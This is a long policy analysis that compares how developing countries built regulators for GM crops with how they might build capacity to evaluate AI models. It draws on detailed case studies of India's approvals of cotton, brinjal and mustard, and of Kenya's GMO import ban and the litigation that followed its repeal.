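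Xinhua's *Yerevan Pathway charts course for biodiversity action, but challenges remain* (2026) reports that donors announced nearly $2 billion in new biodiversity funding at Yerevan. About $560 million of it came through the GEF and a related fund, and another $500 million through a species recovery alliance. Biosafety regulators will have to compete for the GEF's share with projects for forests, wildlife and protected areas. According to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026), the conference also adopted a decision on assessing the risks of GMOs. But governments still need trained people to carry out the assessments.

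At the preparatory talks in Nairobi that August, Pacific island states complained that the only technical support centre for their region lacked resources, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 27 July* (2026). Egypt wanted donors to invest in institutions, Chile asked for long-term programmes instead of separate projects, and Yemen requested help with biosafety infrastructure. Most of the discussion concerned biodiversity in general, but the requests closely resemble the GEF evaluators' 2006 recommendations for longer training and better-equipped laboratories.

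### Who would learn to evaluate AI?

Several sponsors now offer developing countries help with AI. Few of these offers would enable a government to evaluate a model with its own staff designing the test, running it, interpreting the results and acting on them.

| Scheme | Main offer | Ability it mostly builds |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations proposals | Skills, data and computing power; reviews of national laws and institutions | Using AI and drafting policy |
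| Network of AI safety institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | Evaluating models |
| Chinese offers | Training, infrastructure and open-weight models | Using AI |
| American AI Exports Program | Packages of chips, data centres, models and applications | Buying AI |

In 2024 an advisory body to UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a global fund for AI and a network of training centres. Guterres has since put the fund's target at $3 billion, about 50 times what the GEF allocated to biosafety under its first strategy. He wants it to provide skills, data and affordable computing power. These would help a country use AI. Testing AI also requires them, but nothing guarantees that a government will assign any of them to that work.

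UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, runs the closest AI equivalent to the biosafety frameworks. Dozens of countries have undertaken its readiness assessments, which review a country's laws, institutions and technical resources and end in policy recommendations. Like a biosafety framework, an assessment can be useful preparation, but the government still needs a regulator afterwards.

The international network of AI safety institutes is the scheme most clearly focused on evaluation. Nine countries and the EU founded it in November 2024, and in 2025 it took the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One of its joint exercises tested models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages, so a poor country's regulator could contribute its knowledge of local languages to such tests.

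However, Kenya was the only African founding member, and institutes are expensive. The United Kingdom started its institute with £100 million, roughly twice what the GEF first allocated to biosafety in more than 140 countries. A country could run basic tests for much less, but it would have trouble hiring specialists to assess the most dangerous capabilities.

China sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024, which more than 140 countries co-sponsored. It has since offered training for foreign officials and founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Chinese companies also release the best open-weight models, which a government can run on its own computers and test without the developer's permission. The government would still need people who know how to test them, and courses on using AI may not teach those skills.

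The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is mainly a sales programme. Groups of companies assemble packages ranging from chips to finished applications, and the US government helps with financing and diplomacy. A package may include security measures, but a buyer without its own evaluators has to trust the seller's assessment of them. The United States once paid to train biosafety regulators as well as promoting its exports, but USAID closed in 2025 and the exports programme does not replace that training.

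European and American sponsors of African biosafety laws disagreed about how strict a regulator should be, but both were trying to create one. In AI, China and the United States are competing mainly over whose systems a country will use, and neither gains much by paying for an independent regulator that might reject its products.

If AI capacity-building follows the biosafety pattern, most developing countries will soon have a strategy or a draft law, but, as a rough estimate, perhaps a quarter will have a working evaluator fifteen years later. Progress should be faster than in biosafety because testing a chatbot requires no greenhouse or field trial. But AI models change every few months, and people who can test them can often earn far more at a technology company.

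A shortage of evaluators would also affect AI differently from GM seed. GM seed stays out if a government does nothing, but AI comes in, so the shortage is more likely to leave AI use unsupervised than to block it. The exception would be a country that copies a law requiring approval before sale and then fails to staff the office that grants it.

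## India: approvals overruled by ministers and stalled in court

India began regulating GMOs a decade before the Cartagena Protocol. The environment ministry issued its rules in December 1989 under the Environment (Protection) Act, which Parliament passed after the Bhopal gas disaster. Nobody may release a GMO without approval under these rules. India also has far more plant scientists than most of the countries that UNEP helped to draft a biosafety framework. Yet Indian farmers may legally grow only one GM crop, insect-resistant cotton, which the regulator approved in 2002.

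### Who approves a GM crop, and who can stop it

Ahuja (2018), in *Regulation of emerging gene technologies in India*, counts six authorities under the Government of India's 1989 rules, *The Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro-Organisms*. One, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, only follows developments in the field and recommends safety regulations. The other five deal with particular organisms. A company that wants to sell GM maize starts with the biosafety committee at its own laboratory. It then applies to the Department of Biotechnology's Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation, which monitors the safety of research projects under the rules. Large trials and commercial release need the consent of the environment ministry's Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC). State and district committees inspect the sites.

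The GEAC's members come from ministries, research institutes and universities. It was called the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee until 2010, when the government renamed it a few months after overruling it on aubergine.

The GEAC can legally authorise a release by itself, but in practice the environment minister can stop one, because the committee is part of the minister's department and has referred sensitive cases to the minister. State governments can also object, because agriculture is a state responsibility under the Indian constitution. Since 2011, companies have needed a state's written consent before running a field trial there.

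The Supreme Court is the third obstacle. Indian law lets citizens bring "public interest" petitions without having suffered any harm. Two such petitions on GM crops, from 2004 and 2005, are now before the court. Beyond ruling on individual approvals, the court has put its own nominee, the biologist P. M. Bhargava, on the GEAC and appointed an expert panel that recommended a ten-year moratorium on field trials, according to Menon's *GM trial case adjourned*.

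### Cotton: approval after the fact

Mahyco, an Indian seed company 26% owned by the American firm Monsanto, began testing cotton with Monsanto's insecticide gene in the late 1990s. In June 2001 the GEAC asked for another year of trials. That autumn bollworms, the caterpillars the gene is meant to kill, ruined much of the cotton in the western state of Gujarat but left some fields healthy. Mahyco tested the surviving plants and found the gene in them. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had sold the seed as an ordinary hybrid, and farmers had planted thousands of hectares of it.

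The GEAC ordered the destruction of the crop. Farmers protested, the state government did little to enforce the order, and much of the cotton went to market. In March 2002 the committee approved three of Mahyco's hybrids. The illegal harvest had shown that the government could not keep the crop out of the fields, so a refusal would mainly have hurt the company that had applied for permission. The harvest was not evidence that the crop was safe for the environment.

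Farmers across India quickly adopted the approved seed, as Reddy and Prasad describe in *Two Decades of Bt Cotton in India*, a working paper from the government's cotton institute. By 2024, Bt cotton made up more than 96% of the country's cotton, according to PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi group that briefs members of parliament.

How much the gene raised yields is in dispute. India harvested about 300 kilograms of cotton fibre per hectare in 2002–03, about 550 in 2007–08 and around 440 in 2023–24. *Economic Impacts and Impact Dynamics of Bt Cotton in India* (Kathage and Qaim, 2012) estimated that the seed raised yields by 24% and profits by 50%, after adjusting for differences between the farmers who adopted it and those who didn't. The estimates came from repeated surveys of several hundred farm households between 2002 and 2008.

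*Long-Term Impacts of Bt Cotton in India* (Kranthi and Stone, 2020) looked at 20 years of data and gave the gene much less credit. National yields had risen most while Bt seed still covered a small part of the cotton area, when farmers were also using more fertiliser and better insecticides. The gene still controlled one major pest, as CBAN acknowledges in its summary of the study, but the pink bollworm had become resistant to it and other insects had multiplied. By the end of the period, farmers were spending more on insecticide than before Bt cotton arrived.

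These findings conflict less than the two camps suggest. The household surveys ended in 2008, before resistance in the pink bollworm was widespread, and national averages cannot separate the effect of a gene from that of fertiliser or rain. Farmers probably made gains in the first years and then lost part of them as the insects adapted. CBAN also repeats the more serious charge that debts from Bt cotton drove thousands of farmers to suicide. A 2008 review by the International Food Policy Research Institute, *Bt Cotton and Farmer Suicides in India*, found no evidence of a resurgence in farmer suicides after the seed went on sale.

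### Aubergine: the minister says no

Mahyco's next product was an aubergine, or brinjal, with a similar gene to protect it from the fruit and shoot borer, a caterpillar that Indian growers spray heavily to control. It would have been India's first GM food crop. The GEAC judged it safe on 14 October 2009, after three technical reviews of data from 2002 to 2009, the Ministry of Environment and Forests later told parliament. Normally the ministry would have announced the decision along with others from the same meeting, according to BioSpectrum (2010). But the committee thought the case had important policy implications and asked the government to take a "final view on the matter".

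The decision then went to Jairam Ramesh, the environment minister. He published the expert report, asked for comments and held public meetings in seven cities in January and February 2010. Almost 8,000 people attended. On 9 February he announced a moratorium. Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal* reproduces his long note of reasons in full.

Ramesh gave great weight to the states because every state government that wrote to him had urged caution, including West Bengal and Orissa, which together grew half of India's brinjal. Kerala wanted a national moratorium of at least fifty years. Ramesh also objected that Mahyco had run the safety tests itself and that no independent laboratory had repeated them. Brinjal is native to India, and the national gene bank holds 3,951 samples of it. The plant readily cross-pollinates, so the new gene could spread into local varieties.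 Many people at the meetings feared that Monsanto would come to control the country's food. Ramesh said he had no bias against the company but regretted that India had no large public crop biotechnology programme to compete with it.

Ramesh mentioned the Protocol in one paragraph of the note, where he reported a complaint from "some scientists and civil society organisations" that the GEAC had broken the treaty's provisions on public consultation and risk assessment. He then quoted Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration and a Codex guideline on testing GM foods, and concluded that the committee's standards "do not match these global regulatory norms". So the treaty supported a decision for which he had several domestic reasons. The treaty's consent procedure did not apply, because Mahyco had bred the plants in India and nobody was shipping them across a border.

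The ministry took a similar position that December, when a member of parliament asked how India, as a party to the Protocol, made decisions about GM versions of crops that originated there. The Ministry of Environment and Forests' *Policy for GM Crops* (2010) acknowledges that India had no specific policy on this. It lists the 1989 rules first among the texts that guided decisions, then several national laws and strategies, and last the Protocol's articles on risk assessment and management.

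### The case for the moratorium

Ramesh's complaint about the tests was well founded. Regulators in most countries rely on the applicant's data, but they can usually check it with some independence. India had been planning an independent biotechnology authority for almost six years but had not created one. The GEAC's own reviewers gave him more reason for doubt. In 2006 the first expert committee had asked for more studies. A third of the second committee's members had also served on the first, and they now decided those studies were unnecessary. Bhargava, the Supreme Court's nominee, said the second committee's chairman had agreed with him that eight essential tests were missing. The Indian Council of Medical Research also wanted more work on food safety, according to Misra in *Moratorium on Bt brinjal*.

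The director of the government's cotton institute favoured Bt brinjal but warned that borers might become resistant, and that the only baseline data on their susceptibility came from Mahyco. The company proposed that farmers plant 5% ordinary brinjal to slow resistance, but the director thought this figure rested on simplistic assumptions. The pink bollworm later became resistant to Bt cotton, which suggests the warning about resistance was sound.

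The president of the Indian National Science Academy suggested a limited release, which might have been a compromise. Ramesh replied that nobody could confine the crop to a few districts. Labels would not have worked well either, since most Indians buy vegetables loose from small traders.

Other parts of the note are weaker. Ramesh cited the French biologist Gilles-Éric Séralini, who considered the health risk too high to allow sale. Séralini later published a study linking GM maize to tumours in rats, which the journal retracted in 2013. Ramesh also pointed out that about 600,000 farmers in Andhra Pradesh were farming without chemical pesticides. That is a reason to support those farmers but has little bearing on whether others should be allowed to plant Bt brinjal.

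The moratorium's worst defect was that it would last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals", in the words of the Ministry of Environment and Forests. Nobody had the job of commissioning the studies or deciding when the public was satisfied. Although an expert committee favoured limited release in 2011, Ramesh kept the moratorium, as Mandal (2011) reported in *No limited release of Bt brinjal, says Ramesh*. A bill to create the independent authority reached parliament in 2013 and lapsed the next year. Ramesh had good reasons to postpone the crop in 2010, but they don't justify the sixteen years of delay that followed, in which successive governments did little to obtain the evidence he had asked for.

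### Bangladesh plants the same aubergine

Mahyco also shared its gene with Bangladesh's public agricultural research institute, which bred it into local varieties. Bangladesh, like India a party to the Protocol, approved four of these varieties in October 2013. Twenty farmers planted them in 2014, and more than 27,000 did in 2018.

The best evidence on the results comes from *The Impacts of GM Foods* (Ahmed, Hoddinott and colleagues, 2021), a randomised trial with about 1,200 farmers in 200 villages. Farmers in half the villages received the Bt variety, and the rest received the same variety without the gene. Yields were 51% higher with the gene, partly because farmers threw away fewer damaged fruits. Farmers who grew the Bt variety also sprayed less often and used pesticides that were less toxic. Those with existing health problems consistent with pesticide poisoning reported fewer symptoms.

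Random assignment makes this study stronger evidence than anything from Indian cotton, where the first adopters may simply have been better farmers. However, it covers only one season, which is too short to settle Ramesh's questions about resistance and gene flow. It does give some idea of what Indian growers may have lost through the delay, although their gains would have depended on local pests and the price of seed. Bangladeshi farmers could also save and replant seed from these varieties, which would not have worked with Mahyco's hybrids.

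Some Indian farmers planted Bt brinjal without waiting for approval. In 2019 officials in the northern state of Haryana found the crop in a farmer's field and destroyed it.

### Mustard: cleared and then stuck in court

GM mustard did not have an easier time, which suggests that distrust of Monsanto was not the main problem. Deepak Pental's team at Delhi University developed the crop with public money, and India needs the oil. The country imported roughly 16 million tonnes of edible oil in 2024–25, more than half of what it used.

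Mustard flowers mostly fertilise themselves, which makes hybrid seed difficult to produce. Pental's team inserted a bacterial gene, *barnase*, that stops one parent line from making pollen, so it can only be fertilised by pollen from a second line. The second line carries *barstar*, which makes the hybrid offspring fertile. A third gene, *bar*, protects the plants from the herbicide glufosinate, so seed producers can spray a plot to kill unmodified plants. In government trials the resulting hybrid, DMH-11, yielded 28% more than a standard variety. Critics said that the standard variety was old and that newer conventional hybrids yielded more.

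A technical panel cleared the GM mustard in 2016. The government then froze the application amid opposition from activists and politicians, according to Krishna N. Das's *Govt puts GM mustard approval on hold*. According to PRS Legislative Research, a parliamentary committee complained around the same time that environment ministry officials held two of the GEAC's top three posts, and recommended that a biotechnologist lead it. In October 2022 the GEAC recommended release, and the ministry agreed within days. The approval was conditional, and the developers had to study the effects on honeybees after planting began.

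Opponents immediately went to the Supreme Court. On 3 November, with 10 to 15 days of the best sowing season left, the judges told the government not to allow planting before the next hearing, as Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee reported in Business Standard. In May 2023 a bench left its hearing unfinished because one of the judges was about to retire, according to Awstika Das (2023) in *GM Mustard Case*, and the petitions went to another bench.

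On 23 July 2024 the bench's two judges disagreed and issued separate opinions, which together run to about 400 pages by SpicyIP's count (*(GM) Mustard and More*, 2024). Justice B. V. Nagarathna struck down the approval for violating the precautionary principle, according to Manupatra Academy, a legal education site. She objected, according to Bar and Bench, that the GEAC had relied on foreign research and on no Indian studies of the crop's effects. Justice Sanjay Karol upheld the approval, finding that the committee had properly considered the matter.

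People could reasonably disagree about whether foreign evidence was enough. In the same month that the GEAC cleared DMH-11, Australia's gene technology regulator licensed a similar mustard from the German company BASF and called the risk negligible. The inserted proteins have the same chemistry in both countries, but the farms are very different. In the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, the biologists Prasanna N. S., Ravikanth G. and Smitha Krishnan point out that Indian smallholders often grow mustard among chickpeas and lentils, which glufosinate would kill. It would also kill *bathua*, a wild plant that poor families gather from mustard fields and eat.

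The judges did agree on several orders to the government, set out in the Supreme Court of India's *Gene Campaign & Anr. versus Union of India & Ors* (2024). The government had to write a national policy on GM crops with the states, farmers and scientists, preferably consulting them within four months. It also had to check for conflicts of interest among the experts who advise on approvals. The dispute over the mustard went to a new bench of three judges. In March 2025 they postponed the hearing to 15 April because the government's lawyer wanted more time, according to LawChakra's *Supreme Court Delays Hearing on GM Mustard Case Until April 15*. Two of the three had retired by that August.

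The approval was still stalled in court at the end of 2025, according to USDA Foreign Agricultural Service's *GAIN Reports from December 15, 2025* (2025). In February 2026 a panel of ministers took up field trials, aiming to agree on a government policy (EximGuru's *Government panel said to review future of key GM food crop* (2026)). In December, *India a complex market for GM crops with Govt indecisive, say analysts* (2026) still described the government as undecided.

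"Regulatory paralysis" is a fair description of what happened to mustard, even for someone who shares Justice Nagarathna's doubts. If the approval was unlawful, an early refusal would have let the developers start on the missing Indian studies years ago. They still have neither a permit nor a final refusal from which they could learn what to fix. Meanwhile, the government allows imports of oil from GM soybeans and canola, which Indians eat, although the trade minister said in November 2026 that India had never let in GM products (The New Indian Express' *India has never allowed import of GM products* (2026)).

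### Illegal cotton and exempt rice

Cotton farmers are again planting new seed without waiting for the GEAC's approval. A newer type of cotton, known as HTBt, combines the insecticide gene with tolerance to the herbicide glyphosate, which saves farmers the cost of weeding by hand. India has never approved it, but illegal sales rose from 3.5 million packets of seed in 2017 to 7.5 million in 2020–21, according to the Centre for Civil Society, a Delhi think tank that favours free markets. By October 2026 the seed covered up to 30% of India's cotton area, according to a new study reported in Hindustan Times' *HTBt cotton covers up to 30% of India’s cotton area* (2026). Thirty percent of the 12.37 million hectares that India planted with cotton in 2022–23 would be about 3.7 million hectares.

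These numbers are all estimates of a black market, and a small survey gives a better idea of how it works. Down To Earth's *Silent spread* is based on interviews with more than 80 farming households in five villages in central India. All of them knew that the seed, sold locally as "4G" or "5G", was probably illegal, and nearly half admitted to buying it. Farmers who buy it have no guarantee of what is in the packet and nobody to complain to if it fails, and regulators have no reliable record of where it grows. On this evidence, India's caution has led to a widely planted GM crop that no authority monitors, which is worse for safety than either an enforced ban or a supervised approval. Some politicians have taken the farmers' side, and in February 2025 members of parliament asked about the "huge losses" that farmers suffered because the seed was not approved (Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers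 Welfare's *HTBT. Seeds* (2025)).

The government has legally bypassed the same committee for some genome-edited plants. Genome editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot without leaving a foreign gene in it. In March 2022 the environment ministry exempted plants edited this way from the main approval requirements of the 1989 rules. The developer's own biosafety committee must confirm that no foreign DNA remains before the plant goes through the ordinary tests for a new crop variety.

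In May 2025 the agriculture ministry announced two edited rice varieties from public institutes. One, Kamala, produces more grains per plant and ripens earlier than its parent, and the other tolerates drought and salty soil. Chandrashekhar (2025) writes in *Genome Editing* that early field trials suggest higher yields. Farmers could not buy the seed until the institutes had settled licences with the owners of the editing technology. The announcement came three years after the exemption, while DMH-11 was still in court nine years after its first technical clearance.

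Whether a plant gets the lighter treatment depends on how breeders made it, even when its effect on a field is the same. Breeders can also produce herbicide-tolerant crops by exposing seeds to chemicals or radiation and selecting useful mutants. India has released two such basmati rice varieties, and Prasanna and colleagues note that seed companies are preparing mustards. These plants escape most of the scrutiny that held up DMH-11, although spraying them with herbicide would endanger the same neighbouring crops. Pressure to speed up GM approvals is also growing. In July 2026 the agriculture ministry publicised an expert meeting, organised partly by the seed industry, that called for fixed deadlines for approvals (Prokerala's *Roundtable calls for science-based steps* (2026)).

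### Two weeks of permission for AI

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology briefly tried to require prior approval for some AI models, as the 1989 rules do for GMOs. Its advisory of 1 March 2024 told online platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to people in India, to warn users that the output might be wrong, and to report on their compliance within 15 days.

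The timing was political. A general election was weeks away, and a week earlier a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law after Gemini answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

Start-up founders and investors in India and abroad attacked the advisory. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister responsible for technology, said within days that it was aimed at large platforms and did not cover start-ups. On 7 March the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, worth about $1.25 billion, to pay for computing power, Indian-made models and start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept the warnings.

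The permission rule would have been hard to run even without the protests. The ministry hadn't defined "under-tested" or said what evidence a company should submit. It also hadn't set up an office to receive applications, whereas GM seed companies have a designated committee to apply to. Lawyers doubted that an advisory could legally require companies to seek permission at all.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the same ministry published in November 2025, conclude that India needs no separate AI law for now because existing laws on data protection, consumer rights and online content can deal with many of the risks. They recommend voluntary commitments by companies, a database of AI incidents and a coordinating group of ministries and regulators. One of their seven principles, "Innovation over Restraint", is close to the reverse of the reasoning in Ramesh's note: other things being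 equal, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint".

The government has been stricter about AI-generated content. Binding rules that took effect in February 2026 require platforms to label AI-generated media and to remove unlawful content within three hours of an official order. These rules regulate what people publish with AI, but don't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

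### Why crops were slow and AI was not

The Modi government approved GM mustard in 2022 and has defended the approval in court since, so its preferences on mustard and AI have not been far apart. India has treated the two differently more because of who else can intervene than because its governments fear biotechnology and like computers.

Under the 1989 rules, every GM crop needs an official decision, which opponents can challenge in court. The mustard petitioners only had to persuade the judges to suspend a permit. No Indian authority issues permits for AI models, so someone who wanted to stop one would have to persuade a court to order the government to build a regulator. That could be slow, as progress on the GM crop policy that the court ordered in 2024 suggests. The states also matter less for AI than for GM crops, because communications, unlike agriculture, are a national responsibility.

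GM food and AI also face different lobbies in India. Farmers' unions, environmental groups and Hindu nationalist organisations close to the governing party have all campaigned against GM food. AI has not faced such broad opposition, and it has powerful supporters in a technology industry that employs more than five million people. Protests from that industry helped to end the permission rule within two weeks. By contrast, the growers who might have gained from Bt brinjal were scattered, and most had never seen the crop.

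Worry about foreign control was one reason India refused GM brinjal, but with AI the government has responded mainly by subsidising Indian models while leaving American ones on the market. Ramesh had wanted similar support for Indian crops, but DMH-11 stalled even though an Indian public laboratory developed it. Domestic ownership therefore does not seem to protect a technology once opponents can challenge its approval.

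If AI eliminates many jobs in call centres and software services, workers in those industries might become the organised opposition that AI has lacked in India. A serious accident might also lead parliament to require approval before AI models are released. Such a law would probably lead to court cases, and an Indian AI regulator could then, like the GEAC, issue approvals that nobody can use. Without such a law, India will most likely keep regulating AI content quickly and strictly without regulating the models themselves.

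A licensing law for AI would also be hard to enforce. India has been unable to keep farmers from planting HTBt cotton, an illegal seed that somebody has to multiply, pack and carry to a village, and an open-weight model is far easier to copy. A permit system might delay large companies that sell through official channels, but the regulator would know even less about the use of unapproved open models than it knows about the cotton.

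## Kenya: an import ban, its repeal and the court orders

Kenya was the first country to sign the Cartagena Protocol, at a conference in Nairobi in May 2000. It has been a party since the treaty took effect in 2003, according to the Biosafety Clearing-House. It was one of the 12 countries where the GEF paid to put a biosafety framework into practice, and it made more progress than most of them. When the cabinet banned GM imports in 2012, Kenya already had a biosafety law, a regulator and detailed rules.

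The president signed the Biosafety Act on 12 February 2009. It created the National Biosafety Authority, which assesses applications to study, import, grow or sell GMOs. By the time of the ban, the authority had written four sets of regulations. The three from 2011 cover contained research, release into the environment, and imports and exports, and the one from 2012 covers labelling. By then, Kenyan scientists had also been running supervised field trials of GM crops for several years.

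On 8 November 2012 the cabinet bypassed this system. According to a later appeal ruling, Kenya Law's *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025), it told the public health minister to ban GM food imports and the open cultivation of GM crops under public health law, not the Biosafety Act. The ban was to last until a review had examined the long-term health effects of GM food.

### The rat study behind the ban

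Two months earlier, the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology* had published a two-year feeding study by Gilles-Éric Séralini and colleagues. Séralini was the biologist whom India's environment minister had cited on aubergine. Beth Mugo, Kenya's public health minister, cited the study as a reason for the ban.

The study divided 200 rats, half of them male, into groups of ten. For each sex, one control group ate ordinary maize and drank plain water. Three groups ate diets containing 11%, 22% or 33% GM maize that tolerates the herbicide Roundup. Three more ate the same proportions of that maize, grown in fields sprayed with Roundup, and the last three ate ordinary maize and drank water containing the herbicide. The paper reported that treated females died two to three times as often as the controls, many with large mammary tumours, and that treated males had more liver and kidney damage. Newspapers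 around the world printed its photographs of the tumours.

The groups of ten rats were far too small to support conclusions about cancer. The rats were Sprague-Dawley, a strain that often develops tumours in old age whatever it eats, and international guidelines for cancer studies call for at least 50 animals of each sex per group. If half of all untreated rats would get a tumour anyway, a group of ten has a 17% chance of containing seven or more rats with tumours. There were nine treated groups of each sex, so for either sex the chance that at least one group would reach that 70% rate by luck is about 82%. With 50 rats per group, it falls to about 3%. Harm also did not consistently increase with dose, as it usually would if the maize or the herbicide were the cause.

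Séralini replied that Monsanto had used the same strain of rat and examined groups of ten in the 90-day studies that regulators accepted. That was a fair complaint about the regulators' evidence, but it doesn't make his tumour counts more reliable.

The journal retracted the paper in November 2013. Its editor found no fraud but called the results inconclusive, an unusual reason for a retraction. Séralini's supporters also objected that the journal had recently given an editorial post to a former Monsanto scientist. Another journal, *Environmental Sciences Europe*, republished the paper in 2014 without a new scientific review. An EU-funded team later fed the same type of maize to larger groups of rats for two years and reported in 2019 that it had found no harm.

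A short suspension in 2012, while Kenyan scientists read the paper, would have been reasonable. Instead, the minister appointed a task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu. It delivered its report in 2014, but the government never released it. The ban stayed in place for another eight years, although the cabinet made an exception in 2019 for insect-resistant cotton, which farmers now grow.

### Repeal by cabinet dispatch

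William Ruto became president in September 2022, during a severe drought. On 3 October his cabinet lifted the ban and authorised the import and cultivation of GM white maize. It cited the task force's recommendation and the Cartagena Protocol in support of the decision.

Nine days later, the biosafety authority approved an insect-resistant maize for release. Kenya's public agricultural research organisation and a partner foundation had applied in June 2015, more than seven years earlier.

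Opponents went to court almost immediately. Paul Mwangi, a Nairobi lawyer, filed a petition on 13 October. Four residents of the maize-growing west followed on 18 October, the Kenya Peasants League in November and the Law Society of Kenya in January 2023. A farmers' group had already filed a petition in 2015 because it feared the government was about to lift the ban.

### What the petitioners wanted

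Mwangi argued that the government had lifted the ban without public participation, according to *Kenya* (2024) by the Alliance for Science, which favours GM crops. Kenya's 2010 constitution makes participation a principle of government. The complaint also has some force because the task force report was unpublished, so nobody outside government could check whether the repeal followed the advice the cabinet cited. But the cabinet had not consulted the public before imposing the ban either.

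On health, Mwangi wanted the ban to continue until there was enough evidence that GM foods posed no danger, The Standard reported. This strong form of precaution sets a standard that would be hard for any food to meet. The health argument is the weakest of the three, because the study that prompted the ban could not support its conclusions and the major scientific bodies consider authorised GM foods safe.

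The argument about seed is harder to dismiss. *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) describes fears that patented genes will spread into farmers' own maize and expose the farmers to legal claims, and that foreign companies will gain more control over seed. *Kenya Court of Appeal blocks government's import of GMOs* (NationofChange, 2025) quotes David Otieno of the Kenya Peasants League as saying that GMOs "deepen dependency". Critics also blame Kenya's low yields mainly on poor soil and too little fertiliser, which a gene for insect resistance would not fix.

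Farmers won protection for their seed more directly in November 2025, when the High Court in Machakos struck down criminal penalties for distributing uncertified seed. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal refused to suspend that ruling, according to Farmer's Weekly's *Kenyan farmers granted reprieve in seed-saving dispute*. The High Court could rule on the right to save and share seed without deciding whether GM maize is safe to eat, but its ruling does not address pollen drifting between fields.

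### One cabinet decision in two courts

On 15 December 2022 Justice Mugure Thande of the High Court extended an order suspending the repeal. She relied on the precautionary principle and intended the order to last while the court heard expert witnesses on health and the environment. The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal to lift the order, arguing among other things that GM imports would make animal feed cheaper. The Genetic Literacy Project, another supporter of the technology, reported that the appeal judges refused.

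Meanwhile, the Law Society's petition was before the Environment and Land Court, which has the same rank as the High Court. In June 2023 Thande declined to combine it with the others. She found that the petitions sought different remedies and that neither court had the power to hear the other's case.

Justice Oscar Angote of the Environment and Land Court gave the first ruling, dismissing the Law Society's petition on 12 October 2023 in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (Kenya Law, 2023). He held that no law required the cabinet to consult the public on a policy decision, and that the biosafety authority had held its own consultation on the maize. He also held that the Law Society could not complain that officials had withheld information, because it had never asked for any in writing. Angote found that Kenya's laws and institutions could deal with the risks of GM maize,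 but noted that nobody had asked him to decide whether the maize was safe.

He described the precautionary principle in nearly its strong form, but thought that a system of case-by-case assessment satisfied it. Thande had used the same principle to stop the repeal.

Farmers still could not plant the maize after the government won. Angote held that the research organisation also needed a licence from the National Environment Management Authority, and that it could begin the environmental studies for that licence only after the biosafety authority had approved the crop. Thande's suspension also remained in force because it came from the other court.

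Thande then moved to another division, and Justice Lawrence Mugambi took over the High Court petitions. On 7 November 2024 he struck them out as *res judicata*, meaning another court had already decided the matter. The suspension lapsed nearly two years after Thande extended it so that the court could hear expert evidence, and the High Court had not ruled on that evidence.

For four months, companies could import GM products. The biosafety authority issued rules for importing GM animal feed that required millers to keep it separate from other grain and label it, according to Milling MEA's *Kenya strengthens GMO regulations, new rules on animal feed importation*. Feed and seed companies took steps to import GM products, according to a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) account quoted in OFI Magazine's *Kenya's Court of Appeal issues injunction on genetically engineered products*.

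One High Court judge found the petitions too different to hear together, but another later found that a ruling on one settled the others. On 7 March 2025 three Court of Appeal judges thought this contradiction deserved a full hearing, and until then they barred the government from any further action to allow GM crops and food into the country. They did not rule on whether lifting the ban had been lawful.

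Their main reason was that a mistake would be hard to undo. Seeds multiply and cross with other varieties, and the government had not disputed that GMOs are extremely difficult to withdraw once farmers have them. This is a good argument for keeping seed out during an appeal, but the order also covers food, and the argument is much weaker for flour or for grain that goes straight from the port to a mill under supervision.

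The judges wanted a hearing in the second court term of 2025 and thought "a couple of months" was "well worth the wait".

### The position in late 2026

The wait has lasted much longer, and the appeal still appears to be undecided. In June 2026, *FAIRS Country Report Annual* (Gitonga, 2026), a USDA guide for exporters, described Kenya as still enforcing its ban on all genetically engineered imports. Bulk grain needs a certificate that it is not genetically engineered. The cabinet repealed the ban in 2022, but the appeal judges froze the steps needed to implement the repeal. For importers, this has the same effect as reinstating the ban.

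The regulator has kept working, and in July 2026 it told customs and plant health officers to release GM plants, animals, microbes and veterinary vaccines only after it had cleared them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Kenya also has labelling rules for GM food, though it does not let such food in. The rules require the words "genetically modified" after each GM ingredient and exempt accidental traces below 1%.

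Another case reached the High Court in 2026. The biosafety authority filed evidence defending the approval system (Walter, 2026, *Gov't defends Kenya’s GMO approval process, says it meets global standards*). Justice Joe Omido heard final arguments in what seems to be the same case (The Eastleigh Voice, *Court hears final arguments in GMO maize case*). Opponents have also asked the East African Court of Justice to decide how far one member state may admit GM crops on its own, according to *Etappensieg Rutos*, a German news report on the 2023 judgment.

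### The 2026 maize shortage

Kenya's rains failed in June and July 2026, when the maize most needed them. At the end of August the USDA's Nairobi office cut its forecast for the harvest from 4.5 million tonnes to 2.2 million. Kenyans and their livestock need about 4.5 million tonnes a year, so the office expected record imports of 2.3 million (Gitonga and Kimitei, 2026, *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*). The USDA had not yet updated its official database, which still showed imports of 700,000 tonnes.

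Two weeks later, the South African agricultural economist Wandile Sihlobo used the Nairobi forecast in an opinion article, *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports* (Sihlobo, 2026). He put Kenya's import needs at about two million tonnes and argued that Kenya's own policy was keeping out South African supplies. Sihlobo is chief economist of South Africa's agribusiness chamber and a presidential envoy on agriculture, so he represents the likely seller. The USDA is an agency of another maize exporter, the United States, but its report gives enough detail to check how much the ban matters.

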